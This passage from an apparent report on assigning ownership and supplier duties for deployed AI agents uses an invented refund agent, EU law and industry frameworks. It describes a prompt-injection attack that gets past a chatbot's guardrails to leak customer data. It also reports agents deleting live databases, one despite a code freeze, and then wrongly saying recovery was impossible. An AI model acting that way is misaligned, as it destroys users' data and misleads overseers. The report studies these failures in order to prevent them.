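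The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), is a weak basis for governing agents. It expressly excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so a lookup tool that switched from dollars to cents would not be covered, even if it fed a traditional statistical model. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. In April the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

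SR 26-2 describes roles for developers, validators and auditors that resemble the three lines of defence, though it doesn't use that name. Its most useful idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get things changed. Standing is probably the hardest to arrange in many companies. An expert, independent safety reviewer who can write a critical memo but can't delay a release may have no effect.

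Setting up a separate department isn't enough either. According to the guidance, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises it. The guidance also recommends assessing the combined risk from models that interact or depend on the same data, which is the closest it comes to listing connections as separate items.

### Production readiness reviews

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is Google's practice of having software engineers run its services. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* explains how a service passes from the developers who built it to a team of these engineers. The team takes over the service only after a production readiness review is complete.

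One to three reviewers from the reliability team study the service and go through a checklist. They ask, for example, whether an update could affect too much of the system at once, whether the service connects to the right version of the other services it depends on, and whether it reports every error that degrades its answers. The developers and reviewers then fix the most important problems together. The reviewers train the rest of their team, which takes over in stages and receives the access rights it needs along the way. The developers remain available to advise the team. If a service doesn't justify the reliability team's attention, its developers keep running it, so it still has an owner.

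In this arrangement, people accept ownership only once they have the knowledge and access to exercise it. The shop could apply the same rule to connections. The agent lead would not accept ownership of the connection to the lookup tool until the orders team had stated the unit of every amount and the lead had a working way to cut the connection.

Google designed the checklist for reliability, so the refund agent could have passed it even while paying out $4,000 at a time, because it was fast, available and returned no errors. The shop would have to add questions from its hazard analysis, such as whether anything compares a refund with the original payment.

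### Who should own the whole system

The owner of a whole AI system could plausibly come from any of four kinds of team. These teams differ in what they know, what they control, whether they can stop the system and how much pressure they face to launch it.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Control | Authority to stop the system | Independence from launch pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety team | How the model behaves, but little about orders or payments | The choice or training of the model | Can reject a model before release | Moderate |
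| Product team | Customers, policies and the harness | Features, instructions and much of the budget | Usually full | Poor |
| Security or platform team | Accounts, permissions and logs | Credentials and access | Can cut off access within minutes | Good |
| Separate system-safety function | Hazards and connections, mostly at second hand | None, unless management grants it | None, unless management grants it | Best, if it reports outside the product |

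A model safety team is essential where the main danger comes from the model's abilities, but it is a poor choice of owner for the refund agent. A shop that rents its model may not have such a team, and if it does, the team has no reason to know what unit a price is in.

The security team has a better claim to own the whole system, but it should have only an emergency stop. It controls the credentials, so it can stop the agent even if the harness has broken or the product team objects. However, security staff mostly look for intruders, and a $4,000 refund from an authorised account to a genuine customer breaks no access rule. Most of the incidents in ROGUE-AI's catalogue that caused real-world harm also had no attacker.

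Choosing between the product team and a separate safety function as the owner is harder. The safety function is more independent, but it would be accountable for a product whose budget, staff and design someone else controls. The company could give it that control, but it would then also take on the product's launch dates and sales targets and lose much of its independence.

One way to avoid the dilemma, borrowed from banking, is to have one person own the system and another challenge the owner. The owner should come from the product side and be senior enough to control all the parts. In the invented shop, the owner is the operations director. A safety lead, who reports to the chief executive, reviews the hazard analysis and the director's decisions.

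The agent still has an owner who wants it running, so more people should be able to pause it than restart it. An unnecessary pause only makes customers wait, whereas a late one lets the overpayments continue. The safety lead, the support manager and the platform lead can each pause the agent without asking anyone. Only the operations director can restart it, after giving a written answer to any objection from the safety lead, and a disagreement between them goes to the chief executive. This arrangement reverses the pattern that Carlucci and colleagues found in frontier developers' documents, where only the authority to expand a deployment had a named holder.

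The case for a product owner weakens as the possible harm grows. The shop can survive an hour of mistaken refunds. But when a wrong decision could contribute to many deaths, one executive with a sales target shouldn't be able to decide alone, even with a good reviewer available.

### What frontier developers publish about ownership

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the most specific public account of who decides. The policy covers catastrophic risks and creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves model development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments, reviews major contracts and monitors whether the policy has enough resources. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the officer and the chief executive together decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans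 can go ahead.

A joint decision departs from the single-owner rule, but it is reasonable where a wrong approval would do far more harm than a delay. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report themselves if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that other companies' AI already creates.

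The officer's duties could conflict, because the same person interprets the policy, approves decisions under it and receives reports that the company has broken it. SR 26-2 warns banks about this kind of conflict of interest. Anthropic partly addresses it by letting staff take such reports to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer, and by sending any complaint about the officer's conduct to a board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether the outcomes were good.

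None of the officer's six duties under the policy mentions a harness, a tool or a product's settings. Anthropic's post on trustworthy agents calls the model, harness, tools and environment each a "potential point of oversight", but doesn't name anyone inside the company who owns them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise focuses on who approves safeguards for covered models.

Google has written more about the people who run systems. *AI in SRE* argues that as AI takes over routine repairs, reliability engineers should become "architects of AI safety" who define guardrails and govern what autonomous agents do. This would give part of the harness an owner, but the argument concerns agents that help run Google's own services and describes what the job should become. A Google podcast episode, *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, also gives reliability engineers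 a vital role in managing safety at scale. The defences it covers include system instructions and classifiers, which are part of the harness, not the model.

A customer cannot learn from these documents who at the developer can change a coding agent's default permissions, though all three companies may well have detailed internal charts.

### The completed chart for the refund agent

The invented shop's operations director is accountable for the whole system. Seven people who report to the director own the individual rows in the tables: the leads for the agent, orders, data, payments, messaging and platform, and the support manager. The first table covers the parts.

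| Part | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted before a change | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Agent lead | Agent engineers, who choose and test the model version | Safety lead | Support manager |
| Harness | Agent lead | Agent engineers | Payments lead, safety lead | Support manager |
| Order-lookup tool | Orders lead | Orders engineers | Agent lead | Data lead |
| Payment tool | Payments lead | Payments engineers | Finance department, safety lead | Support manager |
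| Email tool | Messaging lead | Messaging engineers | Support manager | Agent lead |
| Order database | Data lead | Database administrators | Orders lead, payments lead | Agent lead |
| Monitoring | Platform lead | Platform engineers | Support manager, safety lead | All other owners |
| Support staff | Support manager | Shift supervisors | Agent lead | Operations director |

An outside company runs the model service, so the agent lead answers only for the shop's own use of it.

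The second table covers the connections, which are easy to leave without an owner because people from both sides usually share the work.

| Connection | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted before a change | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness and model service | Agent lead | Agent engineers | Safety lead | Support manager |
| Harness and order-lookup tool | Agent lead | Agent and orders engineers | Orders lead, payments lead | Support manager |
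| Order-lookup tool and order database | Orders lead | Orders engineers, database administrators | Data lead | Agent lead |
| Harness and payment tool | Payments lead | Payments and agent engineers | Agent lead, finance department | Support manager |
| Payment tool and order database | Payments lead | Payments engineers, database administrators | Data lead | Agent lead |
| Harness and email tool | Messaging lead | Messaging and agent engineers | Agent lead | Support manager |
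| Harness and monitoring | Platform lead | Platform and agent engineers | Agent lead, support manager | Safety lead |
| Monitoring and support staff | Support manager | Shift supervisors, platform engineers | Platform lead | Operations director |
| Support staff and harness | Support manager | Shift supervisors, agent engineers | Agent lead, safety lead | Operations director |

In most of these rows, the receiver owns the connection. The payment tool's notices to the database are an exception. The payments lead owns them because a late notice may cause the payment tool to pay the same customer twice, and the payments lead can prevent this by holding a second refund until the database has recorded the first. The link between the support staff and the harness carries traffic both ways, and the support manager owns it because the pause command matters most.

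The agent lead would have owned the change of unit. The orders lead, who is accountable for the lookup tool, could still have proposed returning cents, but would have had to consult the agent lead first. An engineer on the harness team could then have run one test refund in the new format, seen a $40 order come back as 4000, and asked for the unit to be stated or the change to be delayed. If the orders lead had needed to make the change anyway for the warehouse, the agent lead could have disconnected the agent.

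Two other owners could have limited the damage, though neither owned the change itself. The payments lead owns the connection that carried the $4,000 request, and so answers for the lack of any check against the original payment. The support manager owns the alerts and could have insisted on seeing the total paid out.

If the orders lead had released the change without consulting anyone, they would deserve most of the blame for ignoring a clear duty. The agent lead would still have to explain why the harness accepted an amount without a unit, and the operations director would have to explain why the release was possible.

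### Scapegoats, bottlenecks and excuses

Naming one person as the owner makes it easy to punish that person. The agent lead might have asked for time to test every format change and been told to meet the launch date. They would then be in a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. An owner differs from a scapegoat in having the power to refuse. If the agent lead can't cut the connection, or would lose their job for doing it, whoever controls that decision is the real owner, and the chart should name that person instead.

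After an accident, judgment should wait until the owner has explained what happened. Cranefield and Oren see this explanation as a chance to point out circumstances the owner couldn't control. The shop can support this by recording every request for time, staff or equipment that a manager turned down. Aviation companies must run a confidential system in which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal, and must define unacceptable behaviour in advance.

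These measures don't fully remove the drawback. Cranefield and Oren cite research in which people who expected to be held accountable became more cautious about change and took fewer risks. An anxious agent lead might block every improvement to the lookup tool, including a correction that makes refunds safer. One remedy is to hold the owner accountable for delays too, for example by requiring a reply within two working days and letting the orders lead appeal to the operations director.

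Google's experience shows that safety reviews can become a bottleneck. Its original readiness reviews took two or three engineers two or three quarters for each service, and there were too few reviewers, so services had to queue. Google then built shared frameworks, ready-made code for common needs such as logging and traffic control. With these, one engineer could usually bring a service on board in one quarter, down from four to nine engineer-quarters of work. Google reported these figures about itself, and they are old, since they come from a book that its *Site Reliability Engineering* page says has been completely rewritten after a decade.

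Frameworks also changed who owned what. Reliability engineers looked after the shared infrastructure, and developers answered calls about bugs in their own applications. Without such a division, a central team eventually becomes responsible for more than it can understand. Google's *SRE Engagement Model* acknowledges that the approach works less well when a team's domain is too large and complex.

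The shop's chart divides 17 rows among seven people, and nobody has more than four. The operations director doesn't approve ordinary changes. The owners can also agree in advance that a format change needs no meeting if it passes a shared set of tests. If the shop later builds a second agent that makes payments, both agents can use the same code to compare a payment with the original price, and the payments lead has to review that code only once.

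The last objection is that naming an owner lets everyone else stop worrying. An orders engineer might notice that the agent reads prices from the lookup tool and say nothing, because the connection belongs to the agent lead. Google tries to prevent this by keeping developers involved in running their software, which gives them a reason to care what happens after release. According to TechBeacon's *SRE in practice*, developers look after services in early development and take some on-call duty during business hours, so there is no "hard boundary" between them and the reliability engineers.

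The shop could also adopt aviation's duty to report hazards and apply it to every employee. The orders engineer would have to tell the agent lead about a suspected problem with the connection, but wouldn't have to fix it or even be sure that anything was wrong. A hazard not covered by any row of the chart would go to the operations director. The chart already has one such gap, because the map it came from left out whoever writes the refund policy. Until the shop adds a row for that person, the director owns the policy too.

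## Dividing duties among model providers, tool suppliers and deployers

The hypothetical shop's ownership chart covers only its own staff, but an outside company runs the model and can change it. That company owes the shop only what it has agreed to or what the law requires. In 2026, three industry bodies published schemes for dividing duties between suppliers and customers, and the European Union amended its rules on the subject.

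### From cloud computing to agents

The idea comes from cloud computing, where providers publish a shared responsibility model that divides duties between themselves and their customers. If a customer rents a bare server, the provider secures the building, the hardware and the network, and the customer secures everything it installs. If the customer rents a finished application such as web-based email, the provider also looks after the software, and the customer mainly has to decide who may log in and what they may store. Both sides can look up the division for each type of service beforehand.

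Dividing security duties between a cloud provider and its customers works because each side can do its share without knowing much about the other. A cloud provider can lock its data centre whatever its customers keep there. But a model provider can't fully anticipate risks that arise only after someone has put its model into a particular agent with particular tools, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*.

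The customer may never hear of limitations that the model's developer knows about. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a supplier may keep a risk confidential or may not have noticed it. Better disclosure would help with confidential risks, but not with unnoticed ones, such as those arising from interactions between several suppliers' technologies.

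Agents can also acquire suppliers while they run. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of an agent that calls an outside web service, such as a search engine, to get current information. The operator may not know that the service has become part of an AI system. In cloud computing, by contrast, the relationship starts when a customer opens an account and accepts the terms.

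### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS. In May 2026, CoSAI's governing board approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, which divides an AI system into five layers.

| Layer | What it covers | In the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| AI business and usage | Regulation, usage policies, staff training | The refund policy |
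| AI information | Which data the system may use and keep | Order and customer records |
| AI application | The product, its tools and its safety checks | The harness and its connections |
| AI platform | The service on which the model runs | The rented model service |
| AI model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | The company that trained the model |

Each component within a layer should have exactly one accountable party, the same rule the shop applied to its own staff. CoSAI describes eight roles that could be that party: model providers, companies that serve models to customers, platform providers, makers of agent platforms and frameworks, application developers, data providers, the people who govern AI within an organisation, and users. None of these roles closely matches a company that runs a single tool, such as a payment service.

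As in cloud computing, who is accountable depends on what the customer buys. For example, the developer of a finished application is accountable for the standing instructions to the model, but a company that builds its own application on a managed platform is accountable for them itself. The shop built its own harness, so under this scheme it would be accountable for the instruction that amounts are in dollars.

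CoSAI doesn't always follow its own rule. On a managed platform, it marks accountability for the documents an agent retrieves as "shared". Its summary of cloud arrangements describes the application layer on rented infrastructure as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". A buyer would have to settle both points in the contract.

Autonomy poses a more serious difficulty. CoSAI grades it in six levels adapted from those for self-driving cars. When a person starts every action, the user or the user's organisation is accountable. When the agent acts after approval or under supervision, the application developer is accountable for its behaviour. When people step in only for exceptions, as with the refund agent, the developer shares accountability with the maker of the agent platform.

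This is partly reasonable, since someone who approves nothing has little control over individual actions. But it also means an organisation could become less accountable for its agent by no longer checking what the agent does. CoSAI limits this problem by keeping the organisation accountable for the agent's boundaries and for the means of intervening. The organisation should also be accountable for the decision to stop checking, because it made that decision and can reverse it.

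CoSAI also wants suppliers to prove that they do their share, and suggests a minimum for each kind of supplier.

| Supplier | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Model card, documentation of training data, bias tests, results of simulated attacks, a list of software components |
| Cloud or platform provider | SOC 2 Type II report, summary of penetration tests, agreed response times for incidents |
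| Agent platform provider | Documentation of the agent's behaviour and of how people can override it, SOC 2 Type II report |
| Seller of a finished AI application | Everything above that applies to the parts it uses |

A model card is a developer's summary of a model's origin, test results and intended uses. A SOC 2 Type II report is an auditor's account of whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually several months. These documents would help a buyer reject a careless supplier, but the shop would not have learned from them about the change from dollars to cents, because they describe each supplier separately and mostly cover the past.

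CoSAI covers security and lists safety and hallucinations as out of scope, so deployers themselves have to extend its framework to cover accidents. CoSAI also leaves the consequences of failure to laws and contracts, so a supplier could accept the responsibilities the framework assigns it and still owe its customer nothing if it fails to meet them.

### Four controls and one data leak

CoSAI illustrates the framework with a customer-service chatbot connected to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot reveals customers' personal information. Four parties answer for different controls:

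- The model provider answers for how susceptible the model is to prompt injection, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for keeping its customers' systems apart, so that the damage doesn't spread.
- The application developer answers for the guardrails, the checks on input and the limits on which data the chatbot can reach.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying its data, deciding which of it the chatbot may use, and having an incident procedure.

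CoSAI expects that without such a list, the model provider will blame the configuration, the platform provider will blame its customer, and the application team will blame the model. The list lets each party start repairing its own control while the others are still investigating, which is useful even if they never agree on how much each contributed.

The example assumes that at least one control failed. Suppose instead that all four worked as specified. According to the model card, one injection attempt in a hundred succeeds. The platform keeps its customers apart. The organisation has approved access to order histories because the chatbot needs them to answer questions about deliveries, and the developer has limited the chatbot to those records. Then someone writes an attack new enough to pass the input checks, it is the one in a hundred that the model follows, and the chatbot emails the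 order histories to a stranger.

Each party can show that it did its job, but the danger came from a combination of three properties: the agent had access to private data, read untrusted content and could communicate with the outside world. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes this combination, which some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". One proposed defence is never to let an agent do all three at once. Assigning accountability component by component can easily leave nobody to enforce that rule, because no component has all three properties.

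CoSAI comes closest with a row for "integration security", for which the application developer is accountable. This suits a product with a fixed set of tools better than an adaptable one, because a customer may connect its own database and email account a year after the purchase, and the developer may never learn of it.

A better rule makes whoever assembles a combination responsible for it. The application developer is responsible for the combination it sells, and the deployer is responsible for each tool, data source and permission it adds. The shop built and runs its own agent, so it has both responsibilities, and the operations director is accountable for the result. This rule can be hard on a small deployer, which may know less about the parts than anyone else in the chain, so it is fair only if suppliers have to share what they know.

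### Other schemes, and the companies behind them

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a more detailed scheme. Its AI Controls Matrix distributes 247 control objectives among five roles: cloud providers, model providers, providers of orchestrated services, application providers and AI customers. The association designed the matrix for AI services in general and acknowledges that agents create problems it does not cover, for example when they delegate work to other agents or use other organisations' tools.

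The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) adds an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything an agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. It also defines chains of accountability for agents that pass work to other agents. This addresses responsibility for the combined system more directly than CoSAI does. However, the role gives the owner no power over suppliers, so the owner would still have to get information and cooperation from them by contract.

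The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, published its brief in June. The brief divides responsibility for agent security among developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties whose services agents visit, and users. Unlike CoSAI, the Forum gives tool suppliers their own category, but it describes only what they supply. It says developers "can" anticipate likely uses and help with safeguards further down the chain, and deployers "can" restrict access and monitor behaviour. This division, which the Forum presents as a preliminary overview, is too loose to copy into a contract.

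Suppliers played a large part in writing these divisions of duties. Employees of Cisco, Intel and Meta contributed to CoSAI's framework, staff from Amazon, Anthropic and Google helped review it, and people from Anthropic and IBM co-chair the project's technical steering committee. These people know how the systems work, and suppliers are more likely to follow a scheme they helped to write. But suppliers also have an interest in how much responsibility falls to the customer. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience of software providers shifting the management of risks onto users who had little practical control over those risks.

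The texts only partly support that suspicion. CoSAI asks model providers for a good deal, including the results of simulated attacks, which many companies keep private. The Forum's brief supports the suspicion more, because it lists specific controls for deployers but none for tool suppliers. A deployer can use either document as a checklist, but should do its own hazard analysis before accepting the document's division of duties.

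### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The provider may not be the company that trained the model. Most duties along the supply chain concern high-risk systems, which are either parts of regulated products or meant for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. A shop's refund agent would probably not be high-risk, but it probably would be if the shop also used it to sort job applications.

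That change of purpose would also change the shop's legal position. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an existing system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system but has to help the new one. Since an amendment in July 2026, this help expressly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

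The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, but a disclaimer may not be enough for other purposes under the Act. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, described by Gardhouse and colleagues, a general-purpose system would still count as high-risk if its terms of service excluded high-risk uses but the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The guidelines also cover linked agents whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. If the final version keeps this provision, a company probably couldn't escape the rules by splitting a hiring system into several harmless-looking agents.

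Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open-source.

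This rule doesn't suit agents well. A search engine that an agent calls while running may be free to use, but it is seldom open-source, so the exemption doesn't cover it, and its operator has signed no agreement. Schnurr proposes that only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should owe these duties, and that each should collect what it needs from its own suppliers. This is more realistic than expecting a provider to sign agreements with companies it doesn't know. But Article 25 barely covers suppliers further up the chain, so information could stop at the first company whose own contracts don't require it to be shared.

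Schnurr's proposal would also leave fewer suppliers with duties. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, although Schnurr alone is responsible for its views. The practical argument for the proposal still holds, but lawmakers who adopt it should also decide what suppliers further up the chain must pass on.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of a high-risk system must follow its instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. A deployer whose supplier holds the logs could therefore comply with the law and still have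 no record of what its agent did.

These duties under Articles 25 and 26 do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidance on responsibilities along the supply chain in June 2026.

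The rules for general-purpose models are further along. They have applied since August 2025, and authorities began enforcing them a year later. They require model providers to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on their models. A European company that builds its own agent can therefore ask for it now, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

### What a contract can and cannot shift

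A contract can decide which of two companies ultimately bears a loss, but it usually can't take away the rights of an injured person who never signed it.

An early case involved a much simpler system than today's agents. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02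 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning would probably apply even if an outside firm had supplied the chatbot, because Moffatt dealt with the airline and relied on the airline's website. Air Canada could then have tried to recover the money from the supplier, and its chances would have depended on the contract between them.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make the limit explicit for some kinds of harm. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product has to show the defect and the harm it caused, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a faulty component can be liable together with the maker of the whole product, and the injured person can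 claim the full amount from either. No contract can exclude or limit that claim.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. It would apply if an agent controlling a home heating system overheated the system and burned someone. A customer wrongly refused a refund by the invented shop's agent would instead rely on ordinary contract and consumer law, normally in a claim against the shop.

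Companies can still move costs between themselves. The directive lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small software supplier whose component was defective. In one case, the AI Act lets companies move regulatory duties as well. A company that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system can agree by contract that those duties lie elsewhere. More often, companies use indemnities, in which one company promises to cover certain losses of the other. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a set of templates, includes an indemnity for intellectual property claims and grounds for suspending or ending a contract.

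A right to compensation may also be worth much less than the loss. Suppose the invented shop had bought its order-lookup tool from an outside firm for $1,000 a month, under a contract that limited the firm's liability to one year's fees, or $12,000. The change to cents would cost the shop up to $330,000 an hour. Even if the firm admitted fault at once, its maximum payment would cover a little over two minutes of overpayments at that rate. The shop should focus mainly on contract terms that help it prevent a loss or stop one quickly.

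Singapore relies on guidance instead of new liability rules. IMDA's agent framework, first published in January 2026, is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework advises them to set out each party's duties in their contracts with outside suppliers.

### Terms to ask a supplier for

Five terms would do most to help a deployer carry out its own share.

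| Term | What the supplier agrees to do | How it would help the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Tell a named contact before changing a model, a data format or a default setting | The agent lead can run a test refund before the change to cents takes effect |
| Known weaknesses | Disclose limitations and failure modes, and add new ones as they appear | The shop learns that the model rarely questions an amount without a unit |
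| Logs | Record requests and tool calls, keep them for a set time and hand them over on request | The shop can work out which customers it overpaid |
| Incident contacts | Provide someone who answers at any hour and can act | The payment company can hold refunds that are already in its queue |
| Right to test | Provide a test account and permit simulated attacks | The shop can try unusual orders without paying anyone |

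The notice period has to be long enough for the shop to test the change. If testing a new model takes three days, a message on the morning of the change comes too late. The supplier should keep the old version running during the notice period. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because delaying them would leave every customer exposed. For these, the supplier could give notice as it makes the change, so that the shop can pause the agent while it tests.

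A contract should also name who confirms each assumption both sides depend on, such as Anthropic and Irregular's belief that their test machines were offline.

Suppliers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Disclosing an unrepaired weakness to thousands of customers could help an attacker, and test results may reveal trade secrets. Schnurr suggests publishing general information, sharing sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement, and giving the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party that can check it. For requests under the AI Act, Schnurr would let a supplier refuse to share anything the customer doesn't need to meet a specific legal duty. The more a component affects the risk of the whole system, the more its supplier should have to disclose.

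Template contracts can save a deployer some drafting, but much of the hard work remains. An EU group for public buyers of AI updated its non-binding model clauses in March 2025, as reported in Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the commentary for giving little help with fitting the clauses into a full contract, and finds that the content has barely changed, including the important clause on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The shop also has to use its own hazard analysis to identify requirements that no template will contain, such as that its lookup tool must return a unit with every price.

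### When a supplier refuses

Under CoSAI's plan for putting its framework into practice, organisations add responsibility tables to their supplier contracts within the first month of a 90-day phase. A bank may be able to insist on this, but a small shop that pays a large model provider a few hundred dollars a month will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms.

A small deployer's best chance of getting a supplier's cooperation is to ask for things the supplier can do once for all its customers. Answering individual questions is expensive for a company with thousands of customers, as Schnurr points out, but publishing a list of upcoming changes, an audit report, or documentation that states which version it describes costs little more for ten thousand readers than for ten. Several small deployers could make the request together through a trade association. A small deployer could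 also get the model through a cloud platform, which it would then contract with and which may offer better notice or support than the model's developer.

If the supplier still won't give notice of changes, the shop can check for them itself. In the invented example, the harness could every five minutes look up an old order with a known price of $40, and pause the agent if the result was anything other than 40. At the shop's usual rate of requests, the change to cents would cost it at most about $27,500 before the agent stopped. This check would catch only changes that affect that order, so the shop would need other checks for other hazards.

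The shop can keep its own logs of everything the harness sends and receives, which partly makes up for a supplier that won't share its records. It can also block a changed tool until someone approves it, or give the tool less power to begin with. A lookup service that changes without warning may be acceptable if a person approves each refund, but too dangerous if the agent pays refunds automatically.

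Some refusals by a supplier should stop the purchase. If a payment company offers neither a test account nor anyone to call at night, the shop cannot safely test the connection and may be unable to stop queued payments. The payments lead should then look for another supplier or leave payments to the support staff. If the operations director decides to go ahead anyway, they should record what the supplier refused and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

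## Controlling tools, permissions and irreversible actions

If a supplier may change something without warning, the shop's best protection is to limit the damage each tool can do. Each tool's accountable owner is responsible for deciding how much it can do. In the invented shop, that is the payments lead for the payment tool and the orders lead for the lookup tool.

### What a tool's owner decides

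Most of a tool owner's work is deciding which credentials the tool holds (the passwords or keys that let it into other systems), which actions need a person's approval, how much the tool may spend or do in a given time, who approves a new version, and how to undo an action. These decisions can differ greatly between two tools that the same agent uses.

| Decision | Payment tool | Order-lookup tool |
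|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Can send refunds, but can't move money between the shop's own accounts | Can read orders, but can't change or delete them |
| Approval | Staff approve refunds above a set amount | None needed |
| Limits | An amount per refund and per day | A number of lookups per hour, so that nobody can copy the whole customer list |
| New versions | The payments lead approves each one | The orders lead approves each one after the agent lead has tested it |
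| Undo | Hold each refund for a while before sending it | Nothing to undo, because the tool only reads |

Some products let people make these choices for each action. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. A user can let the agent read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends any invitation.

Credentials matter most because they set the outer limit on what can go wrong. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access that its task requires. Wang and colleagues, citing a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, recommend applying the principle to agents, for example by keeping the credentials for live systems in an account the agent cannot use. Least privilege limits the damage from mistakes, including those nobody foresaw, though it doesn't make them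 less frequent. If the lookup tool can only read, it can't delete the order database, whether the command came from a hostile email, a model error or a bug in the harness.

A customer can restrict a key's permissions only as finely as its supplier allows. In April 2026 an AI coding agent used a key it had found to delete the data of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses, from the cloud host Railway. The Daily WTF explains that Railway offered only a handful of broad permission levels, so a key for changing a website's address settings could also delete the storage behind it. It also partly blames the customer for leaving the key where an agent could find it. That seems fair, but a narrower key would have greatly limited the damage.

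Railway's tool also deleted storage immediately when a program sent the command, although customers who deleted storage through the website had 48 hours to change their minds. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion.

Nobody has measured how much harm least privilege prevents across deployed agents. Kumar and colleagues left tool privileges out of their analysis because too few public sources describe them. The best evidence comes from individual cases with a detailed account of what the agent could access. Such accounts exist for two deletions of live databases.

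### Replit's agent and SaaStr's database

Replit's agent builds and runs software from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with it. He declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing, and by SaaStr's account he warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent then deleted the production database, which held the app's live records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

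Lemkin asked whether he could recover the data, and the agent wrongly told him he couldn't. Replit's documentation already described how to restore an earlier version, as The Stack pointed out, but the agent had no access to the relevant pages. Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was only a demonstration, but that he lost about 100 hours of work.

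Replit made the deletion possible by using a single database for previewing, testing and running an app, and by letting the agent write to that database during development. Any development command that cleared or rebuilt a table could therefore destroy live data. Replit could have separated the databases for all its customers at once. Lemkin could have asked how the service stored his data, but SaaStr says it never occurred to the team that development and live data would share a database. The code freeze could not replace separate databases because it existed only as text for the model to read, and SaaStr found no way to enforce it within Replit.

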